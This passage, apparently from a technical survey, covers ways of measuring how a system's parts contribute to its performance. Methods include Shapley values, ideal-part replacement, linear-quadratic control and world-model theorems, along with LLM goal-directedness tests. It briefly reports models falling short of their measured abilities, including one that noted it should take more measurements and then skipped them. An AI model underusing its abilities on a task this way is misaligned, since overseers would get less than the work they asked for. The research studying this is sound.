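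In the example of the three warning lights, most of the credit went to whichever light came last. Under the rule, each light is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each gets 1 of the 3 bits.

However, a Shapley value does not predict the effect of any change to the system. Nothing the tester can do to the sensor or the tool changes the success rate by 7/16. The value also depends on how the tester divides the system. If an assistant operates the tool, and replacing the assistant with a random one would do as much harm as replacing the tool with a random one, then three parts all have to work and each gets 7/24. The sensor's share falls from 7/16 to 7/24 only because the tester counted the actuator as two parts, the assistant and the tool.

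The shares also depend on the choice of replacement. If the tester disconnects the tool instead of making it random, no machine gets fixed without it, and the total gain to divide is 1. The sensor's share is still 7/16, but the tool's rises to 9/16.

Six components give 64 combinations of working and replaced parts, and 1,000 trials of each would take 64,000 repairs. A tester can reduce this number by randomly sampling some of the 720 orders of the components, but this increases sampling error. Some combinations may also be impossible to build. For example, evaluation and planning may share so much of a neural network that nobody can replace one and leave the other working.

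### Removing a part or making it perfect

A tester who wants to know where to spend money needs a different method, which is to replace each part with an ideal one and measure the improvement. Suppose the repairer has only two warning lights, so she chooses the right repair half the time, and her tool slips to one of the other seven repairs 10% of the time. Her success rate is

$$0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times\frac{0.1}{7} \approx 45.7\%.$$

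The second term covers the rare cases where a slip turns a wrong choice into the right repair. The rate would be 90% with a perfect sensor, 50% with a perfect tool, and 100% with both.

| Method | Sensor (percentage points) | Tool (percentage points) | Total change to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a random part | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| Shapley value, starting from random parts | 16.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
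| Replace with an ideal part | 44.3 | 4.3 | 54.3 |

Removal and Shapley values give the two parts equal scores because the repairer depends on both. Replacing each part with an ideal one shows that a better sensor would help about ten times as much as a better tool. If a running machine is worth $800, a perfect sensor is worth $354 per repair and a perfect tool $34. But once the sensor is perfect, a perfect tool adds 10 points instead of 4.3, so the tester must repeat the measurement after each improvement.

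If the sensor and the tool are both random, making only one of them perfect gains nothing. A manager who tried one improvement at a time would therefore conclude that neither was worth buying.

Both methods assume that the rest of the system keeps working as before. A repairer who has learned to distrust a faulty light may ignore a perfect one, and the test would then show no benefit from better observation. If the tester gives her time to adjust, the result includes the effect of her learning as well as that of the light. The effect of learning can be large, as in Langer and Ay's racetrack agents, where the connection between controller nodes lost almost all its value once the agents no longer had to learn.

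*Draft: The Optimization Toolbox* proposes a finer version of removal. Its example is a glider gun, a pattern in the Game of Life (a cellular automaton) that keeps sending out small moving patterns called gliders. One could flip each cell of the gun in turn, run the automaton and count the gliders. The draft predicts that most flips would either do no harm or destroy the gun, although nobody had yet run the calculation. For continuous quantities, it suggests measuring how fast the amount of optimisation changes as one disturbs each dimension, then ranking the dimensions by robustness. These rates describe only small disturbances, so they would miss a sudden threshold like the one Sowinski and colleagues found in their forager.

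### Units in which the parts add up

Whether contributions add also depends on the unit. Suppose the repairer chooses correctly half the time, and her tool visibly fails to engage half the time, leaving the machine untouched. She succeeds 1 time in 4. A perfect sensor or a perfect tool would each add 25 percentage points, but both together would add 75.

If the tester measures the loss as $-\log_2$ of the success rate, the contributions add exactly. The repairer loses 2 bits. A perfect sensor recovers 1 bit, and a perfect tool recovers the other. The contributions add because success requires both stages to succeed and they fail independently, so the overall success rate is the product of the stages' success rates, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

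The random sensor and the random tool each cause a loss of 3 bits alone, and together they also cause a loss of 3 bits, because a random repair for a random fault still works 1 time in 8. The combined success rate is not the product of two separate rates, so taking logarithms doesn't make the losses additive.

Some proposals add the component measurements anyway. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) scores the quality of an agent's connection to its environment as a weighted sum of observation, action and communication terms, with weights that add up to 1. The observation term can be the share of the uncertainty about the state that the observation removes. With no communication term and equal weights for the other two, a repairer with a random sensor and a perfect tool scores 1/2, although she does no better than one with a random sensor and a random tool, who scores 0. Csaky intends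 the score for testing whether agents invest in better sensors and actuators when they can. A sum may be adequate for that, but it can't predict performance, and the tester has to choose the weights.

### Linear-quadratic control

In one important class of systems, the costs of separate imperfections come close to adding up. Engineers call it linear-quadratic control, because the state responds linearly to the input and the cost is the square of the deviation from a target. Take a state $x$ that should stay at zero and changes according to

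$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad y = x + v,$$

where $x'$ is the next state, $u$ is the control input, $w$ is a disturbance, $y$ is the sensor reading and $v$ is the sensor's error. Both noises are normally distributed with variance 1, independent at each step, and the input costs nothing.

With a perfect sensor, the controller sets $u=-x$, and only the new disturbance remains. The average squared error is then 1. With the noisy sensor, it does best to estimate $x$ from all its readings so far and cancel the estimate. The next state is the error in the estimate plus the new disturbance, so

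$$\text{average squared error} = s + 1,$$

where $s$ is the average squared error of the estimate.

To find $s$, let $P$ be the variance of the controller's prediction of the state just before it takes a reading. Combining that prediction with a reading of variance 1 leaves a variance of $s = P/(P+1)$. The next disturbance adds 1, so in the long run

$$P = \frac{P}{P+1} + 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P^2 = P + 1.$$

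The solution is $P \approx 1.618$, the golden ratio, so $s \approx 0.618$. The average squared error is 1.618, of which 1 comes from the disturbance and 0.618 from imperfect observation.

Now suppose the actuator adds its own noise with variance 0.5. Mahajan and Teneketzis, in *Optimal Performance of Feedback Control Systems with Limited Communication over Noisy Channels*, show in a more general setting that one can treat actuator noise as part of the disturbance. Here the disturbance's variance becomes 1.5, and the same calculation gives $P \approx 2.186$ and $s \approx 0.686$.

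| Average squared error | Perfect sensor | Noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect actuator | 1 | 1.618 |
| Noisy actuator | 1.5 | 2.186 |

Adding the separate costs gives $1 + 0.5 + 0.618 = 2.118$, which is only 3% too low. The missing 0.068 comes from the interaction between actuator and sensor noise. A noisier actuator makes the state harder to predict, so the controller relies more on its latest reading, and sensor errors raise the total cost more.

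The fit is good because the controller can subtract the effect of its own inputs, so its estimates are equally accurate whatever inputs it applies. Engineers can therefore design the estimator and the controller separately, a result known as the separation principle. If squared input is weighted twice as heavily as squared error, the loss due to the disturbance rises from 1 to 2, but the loss due to imperfect observation stays at 0.618.

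That last figure stays constant only because deviations neither grow nor shrink by themselves in this system. If they double at every step, imperfect observation adds 3.24 to the loss when input is not penalised, and 11.09 when squared input is penalised as heavily as squared error. The estimator is the same in both cases, but correcting its mistakes adds more to the loss when input is penalised. So even when the estimator and controller are designed separately, the loss from a poor sensor can depend on the actuator.

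Because actuator noise adds to the disturbance, a tester also can't tell the two apart from the state's behaviour alone. A disturbance of variance 1.5 with a perfect actuator would give the same 2.186. The tester can separate them by turning the actuator off, provided that this also stops its noise. The random changes in the state then have variance 1, so the remaining 0.5 comes from the actuator.

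The separation fails once the sensor has to choose what to report. Mahajan and Teneketzis study a sensor with limited memory that sends symbols to a controller over a noisy link. The sensor and the controller have different information, and each one's actions affect what the other later observes. The best encoding therefore depends on how the controller will use the symbols, which in turn depends on what the symbols mean. They give a procedure for designing the encoding, the memory and the control law jointly, but they found no formula for the resulting performance, and so none with a separate term for each part.

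### Bostock's measure for part of a causal network

Removal needs a replacement part, and its result depends on which one the tester picks. Bostock, in *Mathematically Defined Optimization Captures a Lot of Useful Information*, avoids this by freezing the part where it is. The measure applies to a network of causes and effects with an earlier variable $p$, a later variable $f$ and a section whose influence is in question. It compares how strongly a tiny change in $p$ affects $f$ when the section can respond and when it can't:

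$$-\log_2 \frac{(df/dp)_{\text{responding}}}{(df/dp)_{\text{frozen}}}.$$

Suppose the outdoor temperature drops by 1 degree. With the heater fixed at its current power, the room also cools by 1 degree, but with a working thermostat it cools by only 0.1. The thermostat's score is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. A section that amplified the change would have a negative score.

These scores can be added when each section acts on what the previous one left of a disturbance. If a heater in the hall cancels half of each temperature change, and a heater in an inner room cancels half of what gets through, a quarter of the change remains. Each heater scores 1 bit and the two together score 2 bits, because derivatives multiply along a chain.

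Adding the scores of sections that depend on each other brings back the double counting. Freezing the thermometer's reading stops the heater from responding, as does freezing the heater itself, so each scores 3.32 bits and so does the pair. The scores of two heaters that work side by side don't sum to their joint score either. If each cancels 45% of the outdoor change, freezing one leaves 55% of the change and freezing both leaves 100%, so the heaters score 2.46 bits each but 3.32 bits together.

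The measure doesn't require an ordering of outcomes or a default distribution, so it is easy to apply to a system whose goal is unknown. For the same reason, a thermostat that holds a bedroom at 50 degrees scores as well as one that holds it at 20. The measure also requires continuous variables, so it can't score a repairer who has to identify one of eight faults.

Because a derivative describes only small changes, the score can differ between operating points. A heater already at full power can't respond to further cold, so it scores zero. Bostock suggests adding up the effect over a range of values to find how much variation the section removes. If the outdoor temperature varies by 20 degrees and the heater cancels 90% of the change over 15 of those degrees and none over the other 5, it removes 13.5 degrees of variation from the room.

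### Separate costs for perception and action

Relevant information, the least information a task requires, puts the whole path from state to action into one number. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, divide the path in two. Perception turns the state $X$ into a percept $M$, and a second stage turns the percept into an action $A$. The system maximises

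$$\mathbb{E}[u] - c_1\,I(X;M) - c_2\,I(M;A),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the prices of information in the two stages. The costs add by construction, which might suggest that one could also design and score each stage separately.

The solution rules this out. With information in nats, the best perception has the form

$$P(m\mid x) \propto P(m)\,e^{F(x,m)/c_1},$$

where $F(x,m)$ is the utility that the action stage can expect to achieve in state $x$ after percept $m$, minus what the action stage pays for its own information. The price of action therefore appears inside the formula for perception.

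Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated predator that meets animals of nine sizes, three small, three medium and three large. It can ambush an animal, sneak up on it or flee. Sneaking up works better on small animals, which hear badly, and ambush works better on medium ones. Each small animal also has a special way of being sneaked up on that works better on that animal and worse on the others. Large animals are dangerous, so the predator should always flee from them.

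When the penalty for using information is low in both stages, the best perception uses about 2 bits. It distinguishes the small animals from one another and medium animals from large ones, but ignores differences within the medium and large groups, which don't affect what the predator should do. Genewein and colleagues then make the penalty in the action stage ten times as large. Responding differently to small and medium animals is no longer worth the penalty, so the best perception stops telling them apart. A fixed sensor that reports each animal's size with some noise gives the same expected utility, about 3, but takes in more information than the predator can use.

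When Genewein and colleagues instead penalise each bit of perception heavily, the best percept mainly separates large animals from the rest. This percept gives a higher expected utility than the fixed sensor does with the same number of bits. A tester who scored the two sensors by mutual information alone would rate them equal. Genewein and colleagues found these solutions with an iterative method that has no proof of convergence, so they can't rule out even better percepts.

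### Predicting a whole task from its sub-skills

A tester who knows how the parts fit together can use component measurements to predict the performance of the whole system, even if it isn't the sum of those measurements. For the repairer with two lights and a slipping tool, her chance of choosing correctly and the tool's slip rate were enough to calculate a success rate of 45.7%. If she actually succeeds only 40% of the time, combining the parts must cause failures that separate tests don't reveal.

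Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use such a gap to measure how fully a model applies its abilities to the goal it has been given. They define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{predicted result} - \text{random result}},$$

where the predicted result is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its measured abilities. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can still score 1.

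The tests take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A separate test asks the model only to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues then simulate the whole task 10,000 times:

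1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the actual trials.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from the model's results in the separate measuring test.
3. Choose the two blocks that now appear tallest.
4. Record the true height of the tower they make.

With three blocks, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one is 16.25 cm. Suppose a model's measuring errors would reduce its predicted average to 16 cm, but its actual towers average 15.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random (0.6 cm) divided by its predicted gain (1 cm), or 0.6. Dividing by the best possible gain (1.25 cm) would give 0.48, which combines the effect of poor measurement with the model's failure to use its abilities.

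Three harder tasks require the model to arrange the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The first task provides the heights, and the model only has to name an arrangement. Everitt and colleagues separately measure how many arrangements it can generate, how accurately it evaluates them and how well it picks the best. In the second task, the model must also build the towers, while random actions replace 20% of its own and irrelevant text sometimes interrupts it. In the third, it must also measure the blocks.

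Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running 30 trials for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of their predicted results, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height.

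GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in that task too, but no more than expected from their scores on the separate components. Adding "really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions improved its results in the tower task, but not to the predicted level.

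The gap could come from a failure to see how the steps fit together, which none of the separate tests measures, rather than from a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Training for short answers could also have discouraged repeated measurements. The prediction assumes that models try at least as hard in the short tests as in the long ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gaps because the models ranked fairly consistently across tasks, but all the tasks used blocks, and newer models may behave differently.

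*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also begins with tests of ability, because an agent that always fails may be pursuing a goal it can't reach. The agent tested did worse on harder tasks and reacted to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. Its behaviour was robust to changes in the environment that kept the difficulty the same.

### Holding the coder fixed

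*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates the choice of experiments in AI research by holding the coding fixed. The model under test, called the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets the results, but it can't write or run the code. A second model, the Coder, carries out each experiment and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, even when the Researcher is a person.

The eight tasks include selecting training data for a language model. Each run has a total budget of 120 hours, including 40 hours on one H100, a chip used for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. They ran 20 models six times per task.

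The main score is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. If the expert's final result took 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On another scale, where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert's final result scores 1, Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. Its advantage over the expert in the same runs can therefore be described as more than twice the efficiency or as a 14% larger improvement over the starting solution.

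Dividing the work between two models could itself change the results. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.84 when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 when it worked alone, a ratio of 1.05 with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.67. The test therefore showed no sign that dividing the work lowers the multiplier, but it can't exclude a fairly large reduction. When working alone, Opus 4.8 trained about three times as many models as it did through the Coder, but scored its work about half as often.

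This check covers only the case where the Researcher and the Coder are the same model. A Researcher from another company might describe experiments in a way that suits this Coder less well. The human experts also had difficulty with this. An automatic monitor rejected 5.6 of their proposals per run, mostly because they were too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time, so they were partly learning how to write for the Coder. Rejections did not use any of the computing budget, which limits their effect on the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn state that a different Coder could change the multipliers.

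They also removed part of the evaluation in four tasks, withholding the scoring function and the data for checking solutions, and telling the Researcher only in general terms what it should achieve. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the weaker Opus 4.5. Both models kept between 40% and 50% of their efficiency despite very different absolute losses, as one would expect if evaluation multiplies the value of the other abilities. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The models also built their own test sets in almost every run, so the experiment mostly measured how much worse they did with their own evaluation than with the one provided.

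*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) isolates research judgement differently, by leaving out the experiments. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The slightly newer Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.72 in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, though the interval included 1. The two results are compatible because choosing a promising project and improving a measurable result are different tasks, and only the second provides feedback along the way. No average of the two scores would predict how well a model does research from start to finish.

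Any prediction that combines component measurements requires assumptions about the components nobody measured. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast experimental judgement is improving into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The share of simulations in which better research judgement alone is enough to sustain accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. They assumed that the ability to choose worthwhile problems, which they did not test, improves at the same rate as the ability to choose experiments.

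## What behaviour alone shows about internal components

A tester who replaces a system's sensor or withholds its scoring function already knows that the system has that component. Nobody designed the parts of a trained neural network, and the tester often has only a record of what the network did in each situation. The question is whether good performance in many situations shows that a system contains something like a world model, an objective and a search process.

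### The agent structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question researchers now call the agent structure problem. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes this architecture as having three parts. A world model takes in observations, a planning module proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values determines which outcome the system prefers. These correspond roughly to encoding, planning and evaluation.

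The standard counterexample is a lookup table. For any system that performs well, one can imagine a table that pairs every possible sequence of observations with the action the system would take. Another system that followed this table would perform equally well without a model, objective or search. The hard-wired repair box is a small example.

The usual reply is that such a table would be far too large. It needs a row for every sequence of observations, so it grows exponentially with time. If a repairer reads three warning lights on each machine, each machine has 8 possible readings, giving about a billion sequences for ten machines and $2\times10^{90}$ for a hundred, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Altair therefore proposes limiting the length of a system's description and asking what structure the systems that still perform well have. Another option is to keep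 adding new environments, because a finite table can't cover every situation.

Ruling out huge tables can still leave systems that are not agents. In a maze without loops, the rule "keep to the left wall" always leads to the exit, and it is shorter than any planner. The environments must be varied enough that such rules fail, but nobody has worked out how varied. The length limit is also hard to set. If it is too low, no system within it performs well. It must be at least long enough for an agent, so setting it requires knowing how long an agent's description is.

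Altair hopes for a formula for the least agent structure a system must have, given its size, running time and performance. Since nobody has defined a degree of agent structure, he says the idea is not yet even a conjecture.

### How much an optimal policy reveals about its world

The argument from size is weaker when the right action depends only on the current state, because the table then needs just one row per state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair calculated how much such a table reveals about the environment. In their setting, an environment has a set $S$ of states and a set $A$ of actions, and its rules are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The agent sees the state, has no memory and always takes the same action in a given state.

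An onlooker starts out knowing nothing about these probabilities, which means a uniform distribution over all possible environments. She then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward. If $E$ is the environment and $\Pi$ the optimal policy, Harwood and colleagues prove that she gains exactly

$$I(E;\Pi) = |S|\log_2 |A| \text{ bits}.$$

With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 200 bits. The reward can be any non-constant function of the state. The agent may maximise the reward's discounted sum, its long-run average or, except in some one-step cases, its total over a fixed time.

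The proof first shows that almost every environment has only one optimal policy. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because one can always construct an environment where the two policies differ in value.

The proof shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. If policy 1 is best in some environment, we can alter that environment by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in every state where policies 1 and 2 choose differently. Policy 2 then has the effects policy 1 had before, so it is best in the altered environment. The swap preserves volume, so the two shares are equal. There are $4^{100}$ policies, so learning which one is optimal provides 200 bits about the environment.

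These bits are information about the rules of the world, whereas the Touchette–Lloyd theorem concerns information about its current state. In the workshop, knowing which fault a machine has takes 3 bits. If any of the eight repairs might suit any fault, learning the right repair for each of the eight faults takes $8\log_2 8 = 24$ bits. If the onlooker already knows that each repair suits exactly one fault, only $8! = 40{,}320$ pairings are possible and she learns 15.3 bits. The theorem doesn't cover this second case, because it requires that the onlooker's starting beliefs stay the same when someone swaps the effects of two actions.

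The table is also 200 bits long, at 2 bits for each of its 100 actions. Every bit of an optimal table therefore reflects the environment, whether the system is a bare table or a planner. The policy still gives only a small part of the information about the environment, about 1 bit for every 200 of its $100\times4\times99 = 39{,}600$ independent transition probabilities.

Optimality is a strong assumption, since it requires the right action even in states that the agent almost never visits. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information remains when a policy is slightly suboptimal, and what happens when agents choose at random, have memory or see only part of the state.

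### Extracting probabilities from choices between goals

An agent's behaviour reveals more about its internal components if it can pursue many goals rather than one, because its choices then depend on how likely it is to achieve each goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses these choices to extract the environment's transition probabilities.

Suppose a reset switch restarts a stalled machine with probability $p$, which the onlooker doesn't know. The onlooker gives the repairer a goal she can achieve either by raising a green flag and then having at most $k$ of the next 100 presses work, or by raising a red flag and then having more than $k$ work. If $p = 0.3$, red is better for every $k$ up to 29, and green is better from 30 onwards. By setting this goal for each $k$ in turn, the onlooker can estimate $p$ from the value of $k$ at which the repairer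 changes from red to green, without seeing her press the switch.

A competent repairer can make mistakes only near that point, because elsewhere the wrong flag lowers her chance of success too much. If she always reaches at least half the best possible chance of success, she can choose wrongly only for $k$ from 28 to 31, so the onlooker's estimate is still within about 0.02 of the truth.

The general theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent's choices are deterministic. For every goal made up of at most $n$ successive subgoals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The error in the extracted probability $\hat p$ then satisfies

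$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $p=0.3$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$, the error is at most 0.068. Raising $n$ to 10,001 lowers this bound to 0.0068. Even an agent that often fails must therefore reveal accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, since for $p=0.001$ and $n=101$ the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

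Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have such a model. Its policy can be optimal and still not provide a useful bound on the transition probabilities.

The method was tested on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the error. But the average error was still low, and it fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth, the same rate as when the theorem applies. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work in practice, at least in small worlds.

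### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The method can't work when $\delta$ is one half or more, because a repairer who picks her flag by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and nothing about $p$ can be inferred from her choices.

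Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work better. The agent bets either that the next $r$ presses will all work or that the next $s$ will all fail. If $p=0.3$, one success is as likely as 3.4 failures in a row, so the ratio of $s$ to $r$ at which the agent switches bets reveals $p$. For deterministic agents, the error then falls almost in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem for random agents holds even when the agent can't see the state. Cifuentes explains that after raising a flag, the agent can move at random until it has pressed the switch enough times. This is optimal because the goals have no time limit, so the only choice that matters is which flag to raise.

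The goals therefore resemble questions about $p$ more than ordinary tasks, and an agent that achieves them all must contain the answers in some form. The result can fail when the goals are about what the agent observes. In a world that always looks the same, an agent could be optimal without containing any information about the hidden states. Harwood and colleagues also find the either-or goals unnatural, which is one reason they studied reward instead.

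*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and covers both random choices and hidden states. The agent bets on whether a particular observation will follow a prescribed series of actions. If the chance is 80% and the agent makes the wrong bet a fraction $w$ of the time, it wins with probability $0.8-0.6w$, which falls short of the best possible by a fraction $0.75w$. An average shortfall of 3% on such bets therefore means it bets wrongly 4% of the time.

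The same calculation shows when a system needs memory. Suppose two machines look identical now, but a warning light came on earlier in one of them. A repair has an 80% chance of working on that machine and a 20% chance on the other. A system that doesn't remember the light must bet the same way on both machines about whether the repair will work, so any gain on one is offset by a loss on the other. If the two cases are equally common, it wins half its bets on average instead of the possible 80%, a shortfall of 37.5%. Any system that does better must have stored some information about the light.

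Bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below one half. To find the probability itself, the observer must let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices give the probability to within 0.05. But if the agent's average shortfall is 1%, Nayebi's theorem guarantees only that the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15, so an agent that performs almost perfectly can still have a fairly large error in its model.

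Some causal knowledge cannot be inferred even from perfect performance. For example, if two repairs each work on half of all machines, they might work on the same half or on opposite halves. An agent's choices can reveal both success rates but not which of these is true, because nobody can try both repairs on the same machine in the same condition.

Nayebi derives what he calls informational modularity for tasks that fall into separate groups, but this means only that the memory keeps the distinctions each group needs, and the same part of the system could hold all of them. He also shows that two good agents must have equivalent memories, but only if neither keeps any distinction that the tasks don't require.

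### Information that a system may be unable to use

These theorems apply to lookup tables as well as to agents. An onlooker can work out that $p$ is 0.3 from a table that lists the right flag for every $k$, even though the number appears nowhere in it. A repairer who knows $p$ could calculate that restarting the machine takes about 3.3 presses on average, but the table would be no help with that question.

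Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also suggest that a usable model would let a system find good policies for new objectives without further experience. A tester could therefore set tasks that depend on $p$ in ways the system has never met. Success would be good evidence of a usable model, but not proof, because a larger table could contain those answers too. The case against such a table would then depend on the argument about the size of tables.

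The theorems show much less about evaluation. Harwood and colleagues assume that the onlooker knows the reward, and in the other theorems the onlooker sets the goal. So none of the theorems can establish whether the system has an objective of its own.

These results don't show whether a system searches. Nayebi's agents don't even choose the actions they bet on. More generally, a planner that compares a thousand candidates and a reflex that always gives the same response as the planner have the same policy, so no calculation based on the policy can tell them apart. The test for direct and amortised optimisation can provide evidence of search because it also varies the time available.

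### Comparing agents with devices

*Defining optimization* notes that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. A goal inferred from behaviour is therefore informative only if it explains that behaviour better than the alternatives do.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of how an object moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device follows a fixed rule that picks each move based on the previous move and whatever is directly in front. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Both explanations allow for occasional mistakes. The probability of the observed moves under each explanation is averaged over all the rules or goals it allows, and the explanation's score is the negative logarithm of that average, so a lower score is better. The two explanations start out equally probable, so a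 score 10 bits lower gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of that explanation.

| Movement | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The test gives sensible answers for the first four movements, including the clumsy route to a balloon. But the result for the change of direction depends on the extra assumption that agents sometimes switch goals. Without it, the agent explanation takes 133 bits and the test favours the device explanation. A system may therefore look like a device only because the tester left its real goal or habits off the list.

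The random movement shows another weakness of the test, which is that it has only two possible answers. Predicting each of the four directions with equal probability would take exactly 200 bits, so neither explanation is useful, but the test still gives a 92% probability that the object is a device.

Orseau and colleagues don't claim that an "agent" in this sense has any particular mechanism. One of their examples is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without tree search. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. They treat the classification as relative to the observer, whose prior knowledge and limited time affect both explanations.

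### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024 compares the goal with random action, so it doesn't need a list of devices. For a given utility function, they take the most random policy that reaches each level of performance an agent could achieve, so that the prediction assumes only the agent's goal and competence. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's choices than uniform random choice does.

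Their main example is a mouse that has cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. The most random policy for a given level of performance goes towards the cheese with some probability $q$, whichever side it is on.
2. Its average score for predicting the mouse is $0.8\log_2 q + 0.2\log_2(1-q)$. This is highest at $q=0.8$, where it equals $-0.72$ bits.
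3. Random choice scores $\log_2\tfrac12 = -1$ bit, so the mouse's goal-directedness is $-0.72-(-1) = 0.28$ bits.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, the same as one that goes towards it 80% of the time, because the cheese's location predicts their behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give a negative score to the mouse that tends to go away from the cheese.

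If the goal is unknown, the tester can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The class has to exclude utility functions defined over the system's own actions, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell the tester little.

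The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may differ from the goal it was trained to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square to four and calculated the optimal policy each time. As the task got easier, the policies scored lower for the actual reward. But their score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because they always headed for the nearest squares, which fits a goal of reaching only those squares.

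A related theorem shows that it may be impossible to tell a final goal from a step towards it by behaviour alone. Suppose a repairer works only for money, and her repairs affect her pay only through whether the machine runs. She must then appear at least as goal-directed towards getting the machine running as towards getting paid. This helps a tester who can't wait to see the money arrive, because evidence of the goal appears earlier. But the test can't identify which of the two she represents as her objective.

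To use the measure, the tester must be able to run other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be intractable for large systems. The score also covers only the situations that actually arise, so a small difference in one early choice can lead two nearly identical systems into different situations and give them very different scores.

In their 2025 tests with blocks, Everitt and colleagues avoid some of these problems by giving the model an explicit goal, but the tests don't show where or how the model represents that goal.

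MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same 3 bits to the hard-wired repair box and to a technician who finds the right repair by comparing all eight. They suggest that reverse-engineering a network might identify its goals more reliably than observing its behaviour, including in situations outside the test. They also hope to apply their measure to utility functions defined over a network's hidden states.

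## Looking for the components inside trained networks

Anyone who opened the hard-wired repair box and watched the technician work would see at once which of them compares repairs. A trained neural network is much harder to inspect. For every input, it computes many unlabelled numbers, called activations. A claim that some of these numbers are a plan or a goal therefore needs tests that could show it to be false.

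### Four tests for a claimed component

Researchers rely on four main tests:

1. A simple program can work out the component from the activations, and does so better than it could from the network's input alone.
2. Changing those activations changes the behaviour as the claim predicts, while random changes of the same size don't.
3. The component does the same job for many inputs, including kinds that were absent from training.
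4. If the claim is that the network plans, extra computation improves the result.

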